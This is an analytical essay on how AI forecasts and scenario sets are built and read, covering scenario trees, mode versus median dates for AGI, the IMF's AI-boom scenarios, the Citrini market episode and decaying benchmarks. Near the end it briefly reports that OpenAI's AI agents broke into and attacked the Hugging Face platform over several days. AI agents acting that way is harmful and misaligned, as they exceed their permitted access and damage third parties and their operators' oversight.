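| Signal | Plateau | Continued Pace | Accelerated Pace | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-2, a test with unfamiliar puzzles | Stuck below 50% | No figure | Near human level | 84.6% |
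| Score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software | No figure | Near 90% | Above 95% | 79.2% |
| AI's role in writing software | Productivity rises 10–20% | Productivity rises 50–70% | AI writes at least 90% of code | At Anthropic, productivity is up 67% and AI writes about 90% of code |
| Humanoid robots deployed per year | No figure | More than 50,000 by 2028 | More than 100,000 | 10,000–15,000 shipped in 2025 |

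The third row shows that a signal can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's productivity figure fits Continued Pace, while its share of AI-written code fits Accelerated Pace.

The appliedAI Institute also lists events that should make it reconsider the probabilities. For example, Accelerated Pace becomes more likely if scores on three tests of AI agents all pass 90% at once, and Plateau becomes more likely after a major safety incident. After such an event, staff review the evidence within two weeks, reassess the driver the event affects and revise the probabilities. They publish an explanation if a probability moves by more than five percentage points. The institute calls these events "breakthrough triggers", but in a scenario tree they would only be indicators.

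Readers therefore know which way an event should move the forecast but not how far, since no formula connects the two. One of the listed events may have happened already. The institute says it would shift towards Accelerated Pace if several laboratories reported that AI writes most of their research code, yet by its own reading, AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule for disputes should settle in advance questions such as whether "code" includes "research code".

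The reporting threshold is also too high for the least likely projection. The probability of Plateau could double from 5% to 10% without the institute having to publish an explanation. The outlook can also be out of date. Its August page still based its SWE-bench reading on Claude Opus 4.5, although Anthropic had released a newer Opus model in February.

The institute's list of 33 policy measures gives the planners some support, however. The institute considers 20 of them worthwhile under every projection and another eight under both faster ones. Only five, such as emergency plans for falling tax revenue, depend on AI progress accelerating. If this is right, a government can start on most of the list without deciding between 50% and 45%. But the list doesn't compare the measures' costs, and a government with a limited budget can't fund everything. The 20 measures supposedly worthwhile in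 every case include "moonshots" for new AI designs, which a finance ministry could easily regret funding.

### How a reader would know which scenario is coming

The British scenarios separate too late to help with this question in the near term. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and the most disruptive changes in Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin in 2029. In January 2028, when the example tree ends, an official might see little difference between these scenarios. The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask what they would need to monitor to know which future is approaching, but leaves them to find the answer.

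Planners can reply that only the users of a scenario set can judge well which events to watch for and how much warning they need. A health department and a defence ministry would differ on both. Sarma and colleagues suggest that security policy should respond when AI first demonstrates a dangerous ability, while help for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs, as long as the government has built the programmes beforehand. They also propose reconsidering long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, but warn against letting indicators trigger responses automatically.

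This reply is fair, but it leaves a lot of work to departments that may have little expertise in AI. A scenario set could make that work easier without ranking its scenarios. It would only have to include an estimate of how likely an observation is in each one.

In the example tree, a spending cut has a 40% chance in a slow year and a 15% chance in a trend year. Seeing a cut therefore multiplies any reader's odds of slow against trend by 40 / 15, or about 2.7. Leaving the fast branch aside, a reader who started at 50% for slow would move to about 73%, and one who started at 20% would move to 40%. They would still disagree about how likely a slow year is, but both would know which way to move and by how much.

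Observed events can select a branch only if the scenarios exclude one another. The five scenarios from the UK Government Office for Science do not, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several and perhaps to move from one to another. Its three underlying trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, would suit the method better.

### Whether a scenario set can be wrong

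A scenario set makes a forecast wherever all its scenarios agree. This holds even if the future can be a mixture of the scenarios, which makes almost any outcome seem to fit. For example, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 in even the slowest British scenarios, so the set would be wrong if programmers were still writing half of it by hand then. The set also forecasts that the future will fall within the limits of its axes.

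A set of scenarios can also fail by leaving out what actually happens. The British scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, although the Government Office for Science concedes that laws, institutions or limited access could keep use low. In CFG's Plateau scenario, investment dries up by late 2026. The biggest technology companies were in fact raising their spending then, but CFG's other scenarios don't depend on investment drying up.

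Abdelwahed and colleagues tested a set for this kind of gap. They wrote a program that generates every outcome reachable in up to five events under rules about how countries behave, and started it from the situation of six countries on 1 January 2021. Across the eight resulting scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, all between pairs that were at war in the scenarios. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three.

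But the researchers built the program after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced the rules. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the set included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

This test measures coverage, meaning whether the set contains what happened. Adding scenarios easily improves coverage. A set that included a war between each of the 15 pairs could never have missed a war, but it would not have helped anyone decide where to prepare. A fair test would therefore also count how many outcomes the set ruled out. The British and CFG sets are harder to test this way because they are long stories rather than lists of outcomes.

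Planners can answer that a scenario set should be judged by whether it improves an institution's decisions, not by its accuracy. One of Shell's scenarios in the early 1970s had no oil crisis, but that mistake did no harm because managers had also worked through a disruption before the embargo came. But Shell is a single famous success, and according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning reduces experts' biases is mixed. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its 2023 scenarios, which shows that officials want the scenarios but not that using them improved policy. A department could begin to find out by recording each decision it changes after an exercise, with its reasons, and checking a few years later whether the change helped.

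## The base case and the branch that gets dramatised

Readers of a scenario tend to remember one path and assume that its author expects it. That path could be any of several things, as the example of the family with the old car shows. The family gives the car a 60% chance of passing its inspection, so the *most likely path* probably starts with the car passing and ends with it still running in August. The *median date* of the final breakdown, the day by which the car is as likely as not to have broken down for good, may fall in the following spring, after the window closes. The *path told in detail* is the grandfather's favourite, a breakdown on an Alpine pass. The *path with the gravest consequences* is a brake failure on the motorway, which hardly anyone mentions.

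Forecasts about AI invite the same confusion, partly because a single year often has to stand for all four.

### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* is named after the year its authors thought most likely for the arrival of AGI when they published the story in April 2025. That year is the *mode* of their forecast. The *median* is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and it can be later than the mode when the event could happen soon but could also take decades.

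| AGI arrives in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031 or later, or never | 40% | 100% |

This forecaster's most likely single year for AGI, the mode, is 2027, but they give it only an 18% chance and expect AGI to come later. The cumulative probability reaches 50% at the end of 2029, the median.

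The mode, unlike the median, also depends on where the author draws the boundaries between periods or branches. In the table, 2027 is the most likely single year, but 2028 and 2029 together have 25%. The trend branch of the example tree likewise has a probability of 55% partly because it covers 12 points of the capability index. If the author split that range into two equally likely parts, each would have 27.5%, hardly more than the fast branch.

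Several newspapers confused the two measures when the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead replied on 27 January 2026 in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied the team was once confident that a major AI milestone would arrive in 2027. Some papers had also compared the old mode with the new model's output when every input is set to its median, a third measure that can be far from the median of the model's results. And the papers had presented results based on Lifland's inputs, which the project's website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view.

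The correct comparison sets medians against medians.

| Forecaster | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median therefore moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. A reader who starts from 2027 would instead calculate a shift of three to four years for Kokotajlo and more than seven for Lifland. The papers correctly reported the direction of the change, since both men became less sure that AGI was close.

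The AI Futures Project took some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had already added a note about the mode to the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. But the title still includes a year, and most people who have heard of the story have probably not read the foreword.

### Why detail makes a path feel likelier

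Adding an event to a path can never make the path more probable, because one more thing has to happen, but it often makes the path seem more plausible. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination, and 85% of them thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

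Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982, they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

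The invasion explains the break in relations, and an event is easier to believe when it has an explanation. In *AI 2027* and similar stories, each month's events likewise explain the next month's.

But the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. An invasion could have caused relations to break down. The first group may have guessed too low because few of its members thought of one, in which case the detail corrected a mistake. A story can alert readers to an outcome they had overlooked and still make them overestimate the chance that it will happen in the way the story describes.

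Tversky and Kahneman also found that wording a question in counts instead of percentages reduces errors. In a question about a health survey of men, 65% of respondents gave a higher percentage for "over 55 and has had a heart attack" than for "has had a heart attack". Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description. An author could similarly write that a path occurs in about 33 of 100 possible futures.

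A vivid path also draws attention away from whatever the author left out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each would cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% to the last category, "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had assigned a combined 39%. The second group's figure for "all other problems" should have been 46.8%, but it was 14%. Only about a sixth of the missing probability went to that category, and the group spread the rest over the causes it could see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes. People also gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches.

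A scenario with two endings resembles the shortened diagram. Readers see the race and the slowdown, and few will think to reserve a large share of the probability for a future in which neither committee vote takes place. A residual branch labelled with its probability makes that share explicit.

Writing more stories may not solve the problem. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked specialists and other observers of politics to estimate the probabilities of possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan, before and after working through detailed scenarios. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures tended to add up to more than 100%. The exercise affected "foxes", flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas, more than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with a single idea. Foxes normally forecast better, but they found something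 to believe in every story, and their forecasts got worse.

This result is awkward for people who write scenarios to open readers' minds. A tree offers a simple defence because its branch probabilities must add up to 100%, and an author who raises one has to decide which other to lower. These studies used short descriptions and guided exercises, so they can only suggest how strongly a story as long as *AI 2027* affects its readers.

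### Baselines and alternatives at the Federal Reserve

Central bank economists present the expected path and the dramatic ones together but label them differently. Before each meeting on interest rates, US Federal Reserve staff give policymakers a briefing called the Tealbook, which contains one *baseline* projection and several *alternative scenarios*, each with its own story. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the charts from December 2018, in which the staff drew six alternatives around the baseline: a recession that starts in the financial system, a stronger supply side, supply constraints, greater sensitivity to interest rates, a slowdown abroad, and lower oil prices.

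Nobody could mistake the financial recession for the staff's forecast, because the baseline runs through the middle of the same chart. The staff did not say how likely the recession was, however. Elsewhere in the chapter, a table gave a 5% chance that growth over the next four quarters would fall short of the forecast by 1.7 percentage points or more, without saying what would cause it. As Adrian and colleagues put it, the stories had no probabilities and the probabilities had no stories. (None of the six alternatives was a pandemic, which caused the next recession.)

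Central bankers disagree about whether to give more weight to *fan charts*, which show a range of outcomes widening over time, or to narrative scenarios. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts in 2024, found its fan charts hard to interpret, and recommended relying more on scenarios. Adrian and colleagues think forecasters don't have to choose, and propose a way to connect the two, called *Scenario Synthesis*.

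The method begins with a *reference distribution*, a statistical forecast that gives a probability for every outcome but no explanations. Next, the economists turn each scenario into a distribution too, by asking what range of outcomes it would produce if it happened. They then look for weights that add up to 100% and make the blend of scenarios match the reference as closely as possible. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the distributions for three scenarios and r is the reference, they want

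w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ ≈ r

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

| Next year's growth | If the recession happens | If the baseline happens | If the boom happens | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| 1% to 3% | 20% | 80% | 30% | 63% |
| Above 3% | 0% | 10% | 70% | 14% |

Weights of 20% for the recession, 70% for the baseline and 10% for the boom reproduce the last column exactly. For growth below 1%, the sum is (0.20 × 80%) + (0.70 × 10%) + (0.10 × 0%) = 23%. No other weights fit all three rows, so the statistical forecast implies a 20% chance of the recession story.

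A poor match can also show that a scenario is missing. Suppose the reference gave a 5% chance of output shrinking by a tenth, but no scenario could produce that. No set of weights would match the reference, which would give the economists a warning that Fischhoff's car owners did not have.

The weights are only as reliable as the reference, which usually comes from past data. They also can't distinguish between two scenarios with the same outcomes. If an AI crash and an oil crisis would lower growth equally, the method can assign 20% to the pair but can't divide that between them unless the economists add a variable that differs between the two, such as the price of oil. Adrian and colleagues therefore say that the method attaches probabilities to named risks only under clear conditions.

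Epoch AI's prediction interval for its capability index is the nearest thing to a reference distribution for AI. An author could use it to weight stories about fast and slow progress, and would then have to explain any departure from it. The example tree's 25% for the fast branch would need such an explanation, because the interval implied less than 5%. No comparable data exist for the chance that Congress passes an AI law, so the author has to rely on judgment.

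### The IMF's three endings for the AI boom

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied the same layout to AI in October 2026. In its baseline, the world economy grows by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that this projection assumes the boom in demand for AI will moderate. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts its risk assessment in a separate box, with charts of forecast uncertainty and of each scenario's effect on output.

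Three of the scenarios concern AI. 葛 (2026) gives the main figures, all measured against the baseline, in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

| Scenario | What happens | World output | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | AI spreads faster and raises productivity by 0.8% over ten years, with two thirds of the gain in the first five | 0.6% higher by 2029, nearly 1% in the long run | Inflation stays moderate |
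| Capacity bottlenecks | Asian hardware suppliers can't keep up, high-tech prices jump and productivity gains come later | 0.2% higher by 2029 | US inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028, and US interest rates rise by about 0.7 points |
| Market correction | Productivity disappoints, investors reassess technology companies and US shares fall by 20% | 1.1% lower by 2028 | Output falls by 1.8% in the US and 1.7% in the Asian economies that supply AI hardware |

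The IMF stressed that the crash was not a forecast and did not say which of the three scenarios was most likely, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage. The report's headline mentions three endings but gives a figure only for the crash, which could take up to 1.3 percentage points off global growth in 2028. That figure is for growth in a single year, whereas the 1.1% in the table is a difference in the level of output. Editors are likely to single out the gravest scenario in any set because it makes the best headline.

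Deniz Igan, who heads the IMF's work on the world economy, told 葛 that the IMF wrote three scenarios because the future is so uncertain, and that the aim is to find policies that work as well as possible in each. But some policies help in one scenario and hurt in another, and the IMF doesn't give the probabilities needed to weigh them, so readers have to judge those themselves. A crash would lower world output by about 1.1% and strong returns would raise it by about 0.6%, so the risks to output are mostly on the downside unless strong returns are almost twice as likely as a crash.

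They also need to know what the baseline already contains. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, writes that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That would add about 5% to output over ten years, far more than the gain of nearly 1% under strong returns. The two figures could be compatible if the baseline already includes much of the benefit from AI, but readers who see only one would form very different ideas of what the IMF expects, depending on which one they see.

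The baseline itself depends on assumptions. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF's baseline assumes the Strait of Hormuz, which a war in the Middle East has closed to much of its oil traffic, will reopen in March 2027. In April 2026, the IMF had found it so hard to choose consistent assumptions about the war that it published a "reference forecast" instead of its usual baseline. That forecast, in the spring *World Economic Outlook*, assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of 2026. Six months later the strait was still not fully open, and the IMF had to revise its assumptions.

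### A baseline that means "no shocks"

Strange Loop Canon's *World 2030* uses "baseline" in yet another sense. It simulates the US economy from late 2026 to late 2030 in six-month turns. Nine groups, including AI laboratories, large employers, banks and insurers, workers, and the Federal Reserve, move at the same time without seeing one another's choices. A referee settles conflicts by fixed rules, such as how long it takes to build a power station.

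The simulation's three branches share one path through 2027. The baseline then continues without any outside shock. In Automated Assurance, insurers, regulators and courts begin accepting mathematical proofs that software does what it should in early 2028, which cuts the cost of checking and replacing old systems by 80%. In Credit Crunch, private lending funds stop investors from withdrawing their money, and Congress passes a law against bailouts.

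| Result in late 2030 | Baseline | Automated Assurance | Credit Crunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology shares (late 2026 = 100) | 78 | 109 | 85 |
| Entry-level office hiring (late 2026 = 100) | 61 | 58 | 64 |
| Economic growth | 2.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Company IT systems ready for AI agents | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 3.75% | 3.75% | 3% |

In Strange Loop Canon's scenarios, technology shares do worse in the undramatic baseline than after a credit crash. A crash clears bad debts quickly, whereas in the baseline lenders keep weak software companies alive for years.

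The baseline may not be the base case, either. If each half-year turn had a 10% chance of a serious shock, the chance of getting through all eight without one would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. *World 2030* gives no probability for any branch, so "baseline" describes how the author set up the simulation, not what he expects.

Strange Loop Canon presents results that hold in all three branches as "invariants". These are the claims most likely to help somebody who doesn't know which branch is coming, but at least one of them follows largely from the rules. The simulation fixes digital goods at 5% of what consumers buy. In the baseline their prices fall by 3.6% a year while everything else rises by 2.93%, so inflation is

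(0.95 × 2.93%) + (0.05 × −3.6%) ≈ 2.6%

Even a steep fall in digital prices could hardly have lowered inflation under that rule. The fall of about 40% in entry-level hiring is more interesting, because it depends on how the groups behave. But each branch has only one run, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 78 and 85 for technology shares is due to chance. In the Freeciv study, Lee, Merrill and colleagues replayed each game 1,000 times to answer this kind of question.

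*World 2030* begins with more than $250 billion a year of capital spending on cloud computing, but the four largest spenders' plans for 2026 total about $740 billion. A narrower definition may explain some of the difference. If the simulation does start with too small a boom, it may also underestimate a crash.

### The scenario nobody wrote down

Even an organisation that has never published a baseline has one, because its current plans and investments take a particular future for granted, often without anybody having said so. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues call this future the *ghost scenario* in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. For example, a company that signs a ten-year office lease assumes that it will still have staff to work there.

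The ghost scenario differs from a base case in that nobody has weighed it against the alternatives. It may contain a trend that managers like, or one that ended two years ago. Ramirez and colleagues describe how two companies identified theirs. At Fazer, a Finnish maker of food and confectionery, the strategy team interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers all agreed the business was making, many of them about its supply of raw materials. The team then wrote scenarios that contradicted the most important ones. In one, climate change badly damages the crops Fazer needs and the countermeasures fail. Until then, managers had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of reducing emissions.

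Unum Limited, a British employee benefits insurer, did the same in early 2025. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. Unum insures people through their employers, so its sales depend on that expectation being right. At a workshop, staff received cards with opposite claims, such as that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale, and worked out how events could lead to each outcome by 2040. The final set contained the ghost scenario and three alternatives, so executives could compare their assumptions with other possible outcomes.

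A tree about near-term AI should include a branch for the reader's ghost scenario, even if the author considers it unlikely. A ministry that plans to train 5,000 junior programmers over the next three years already assumes one future for programming. The tree is more useful to that ministry if it includes this future, along with its probability and an event that would rule it out. Ramirez and colleagues would probably object to the probability, since they want scenarios to be "plausible, not probable" and think it is impossible to judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. But the ministry has already committed its money to one future, and a rough number would at least show how much risk it is taking.

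### When readers took a story for a forecast

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced office workers on a huge scale. The workers stop spending, loans and mortgages go bad, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

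The essay was clearly labelled as a scenario. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces its opening, which calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", and Greenberg notes in *How Dangerous Is This Market?* that its subheading was "Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future". One day later, the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) was "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", which kept the number and the date but left out the label.

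The S&P 500 also fell by more than 1%, and shares in large companies named in the essay fell by between 4% and 8%, according to CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the fall as possibly the first to be partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which thousands of listeners mistook for news.

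The fall in prices is weaker evidence of a misunderstanding than the headline is. If a crash would cost investors 38%, raising its probability by 2.6 percentage points lowers the value of shares by about 1% (0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%). Investors could have known that the essay was a thought exercise and still sold because they decided such a crash was slightly more likely than they had assumed. Other news also moves markets, and we can't separate the causes using a single day's prices. The case therefore shows that one outlet turned a scenario into a forecast, but we don't know how many investors did the same.

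Critics attacked the essay as they would a forecast. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded with a report that used current economic data to argue against the crisis (Fortune, 2026). Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, objected that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has while every force that normally counteracts a crisis failed at once. This is the conjunction problem again, since each step follows from the one before and the essay's path needs all of them.

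A prediction market put the probability of the "Citrini scenario" at about 29%, according to Octagon AI. That is strikingly high for a path with so many steps. The figure would make more sense for a broader question, such as whether shares or employment will fall sharply for any reason, so readers would need the market's exact terms to interpret it.

### What a dramatised branch should carry with it

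An author can have good reasons to describe an unlikely branch in detail. Citrini's stated reason was that few people had explored the possibility that AI succeeds and the economy suffers for it. Lifland gives a similar reason for *AI 2027* in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that the team found no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. An unlikely path can also matter more than a likely one if its consequences are much worse, as planners who prepare for a war over Taiwan point out. Readers have often already planned for the most likely path, so a detailed account of it may teach them little.

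The full sequence of events in a long story is always improbable, so it makes little sense to criticise a story for that alone. It is more useful to consider the probability of the branch the story illustrates.

This defence works only if the author says which branch that is and gives its probability. For a story about a spending cut in a slow year, the label could read: "This story illustrates the 'slow, cut' branch, which I consider 8% likely. I invented details such as names and months. The most likely branch, at 47%, is 'trend, no cut', in which AI improves at its recent pace and the companies keep spending. I chose the less likely branch because governments have prepared less for it." The 8% is the probability of the whole branch, including every other way a slow year and a cut could come about.

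A story about when something arrives also needs dates. The mode alone misled readers of *AI 2027*, so an author should add the median and a range, such as the dates by which the event has a 10% and a 90% chance of having happened. An author who doesn't believe in giving probabilities can follow the IMF's example and say in the label that the scenarios are not forecasts and are in no order of likelihood. That at least stops readers from assuming the longest story is the most likely, although they still have to estimate the odds before using the scenarios to make an expensive decision.

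The position of the label matters too. Citrini put its warning at the top of the essay, and Invezz still omitted it. A title with a date or a precise loss will be repeated more widely than any foreword, so the safest place for a probability is next to the number people will quote.

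## Whether a trigger can be fixed in advance

A label can show readers how likely a branch is, but they also need to know when events have followed that branch. The family with the old car can leave that judgment to the testing station, which has no stake in the result and follows set rules. AI has few such independent judges, so an author can specify a source, a threshold, a date and a rule for disputes, and still find a year later that nobody can say whether the trigger fired.

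### Reassessment without trip wires

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues call for concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI automating more than 50% of AI research, but warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds of ability are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what it means when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay hard for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

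The two positions are compatible because a trigger can require a reassessment without determining the action. If AI did more than half of AI research, officials would have to revise any plan that assumes slow progress, but they could still choose the new plan. In the example tree, spending guidance below $740 billion selects the branch with a cut. A ministry using the tree could agree beforehand to meet within a month of such guidance, and leave open what it will decide.

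The lack of response to earlier milestones can also support the opposite view. Perhaps governments did nothing because they had promised nothing, and a promise to hold a meeting is easy to keep without achieving much. An automatic response makes most sense when delay is dangerous and a mistake is easy to undo. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe safety alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A needless pause wastes some computing time, but a needless law can stay in force for years, so a legislature has better reason to commit only to reassessment.

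### RAND's five areas to watch

Sarma and colleagues list five areas for tracking AI progress. The last column of the table, added here, shows what an author would still need to turn each row into a trigger.

| Area | What to watch | Status in the RAND report | Still needed for a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Scores on tests that resist memorisation | Models match experts on some tests but stay well below them on others, such as ARC-AGI-2 | A named test, a score and a date |
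| Automation of AI research | The share of research tasks AI does, and its part in new ideas | AI reportedly makes researchers much more productive, but people still set the direction | A definition of "share", and the laboratories' data |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, use beyond pilot projects, national statistics | Some workers gain, but national statistics show no effect yet | A statistical series that can move within the window |
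| Spending on computing power | The cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | The largest runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | A published cost for each run |
| Abilities that matter to national security | Tests of hacking, biological and autonomous abilities | Models know a lot but can carry out few complex operations alone | An agency willing to publish its results |

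Each row is relevant to a question experts disagree about. For example, the research automation row is relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development, and the economic usefulness row to how long new abilities take to change the economy. But no row has a threshold or a deadline, so all five would be indicators in a scenario tree.

The row on computing power comes closest to a trigger, because another chapter gives a dollar figure. Sarma and colleagues expect training runs that cost at least $10 billion to provide the most informative evidence about the limits of current methods. "A developer spends $10 billion on one training run by the end of 2027" would be a usable trigger if developers published their costs.

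### Measures that wear out or change

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and an AI solves one if its fix passes automatic checks. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, and it became a standard way to report progress in coding. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro.

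The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were to blame. It audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is at least

0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.164

or about 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every problem correctly, but not in the particular way those checks expected, could score as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

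A model can cross a high benchmark threshold for reasons other than faster progress. The appliedAI Institute expects a SWE-bench score above 95% if progress accelerates. If it means SWE-bench Verified, a model could pass 95% partly by remembering the expected answers, and the score would then exaggerate the acceleration.

Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It runs only 484 of the 500 problems, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software that models use to work on them. An upgrade like that can push a score over a threshold even if the model hasn't changed, so whoever sets a trigger has to specify who runs the test and with what setup.

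Some tests have stopped being useful as models improved. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts' score of roughly 90%. Later models scored in the high 80s, so the test was barely useful for comparing them. Sarma and colleagues say leading tests often reach this point within two years of release. A well-known test may therefore stop being useful soon after an author chooses it for a 14-month tree.

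A benchmark can also change after a forecast has been made about it. OSWorld measures how well AI operates a computer. Its makers at XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking it before its release in April 2024, but later collected about 300 reports of problems. In July 2025 they replaced it with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. *AI 2027*, published three months earlier, had forecast a score of 65% on the original version in mid-2025.

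*Checking in on AI-2027*, a forum post from October 2025, compared the forecast with Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 62% on the new version of the test. One commenter objected that the old and new tests differed and estimated the best score on the old one at about 56%. The author replied that skilled people score around 70% on both. They also disagreed about whether the new version was easier, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored higher on it than on the old one (36%, up from 28%) while OpenAI's Operator scored lower (31%, down from 38%).

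The example tree's rule for converting scores through two reference models would give nonsense here. Ten points between the two models on the old test, from 28 to 38, correspond to a fall of five points on the new one, from 36 to 31. The old threshold of 65% lies 37 points above Sonnet 3.7's old score, so its equivalent would be

36 − (37 × 0.5) = 17.5

and a model would pass by scoring 17.5% or less. Conversion works when Epoch AI refits its index to much the same results, but it can't repair a test whose tasks have changed.

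OSWorld has kept changing since. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the task instructions had changed again after the July update, and that about another 10% of the tasks rely on live data. XLANG Lab has also released a harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the leaderboard for this version reports both the share of tasks an AI completes in full and an average that gives credit for partial success. As a result, "65% on OSWorld" could now refer to any of three tests, and to either of two scores on the newest one.

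### Facts that only a laboratory knows

Sarma and colleagues' example, AI automating more than 50% of AI research, sets a clear threshold, but there is no public data for measuring it. They acknowledge that the most informative data, such as records of who wrote which code and how experiments ran, belongs to the laboratories. Outsiders hear largely from researchers at those laboratories, who have reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes.

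Researchers may also misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a METR trial from 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about late 2026. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason not to base a trigger on a staff survey.

Even a laboratory that opened its records would have to decide how to measure AI's share of its research. AI could write 90% of the code, run half of the experiments and propose very few of them, and any of these figures could count as its share. A high share need not mean faster progress either, because more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

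Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to agree on standard measures and share them confidentially, perhaps through a trusted consortium. They expect individual companies to hesitate, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. A government with access to the data could follow a trigger based on these measures, but a public tree would need published figures, such as an annual statement from each company under a common definition. Until such figures exist, the tree's author should treat the share of automated research as an indicator rather than a trigger.

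### Status notes that age

According to a table in RAND's report, the best models remain "well below expert level" on ARC-AGI-2. The report's previous chapter gives scores of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Claude Opus 4.6, as of 20 February 2026. RAND published the report in April. A reader who relied on the table might have set a trigger at 80%, which Gemini 3 Deep Think had already passed.

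The note on national security became outdated almost as fast. It says models have limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own, but within about three months hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face over several days.

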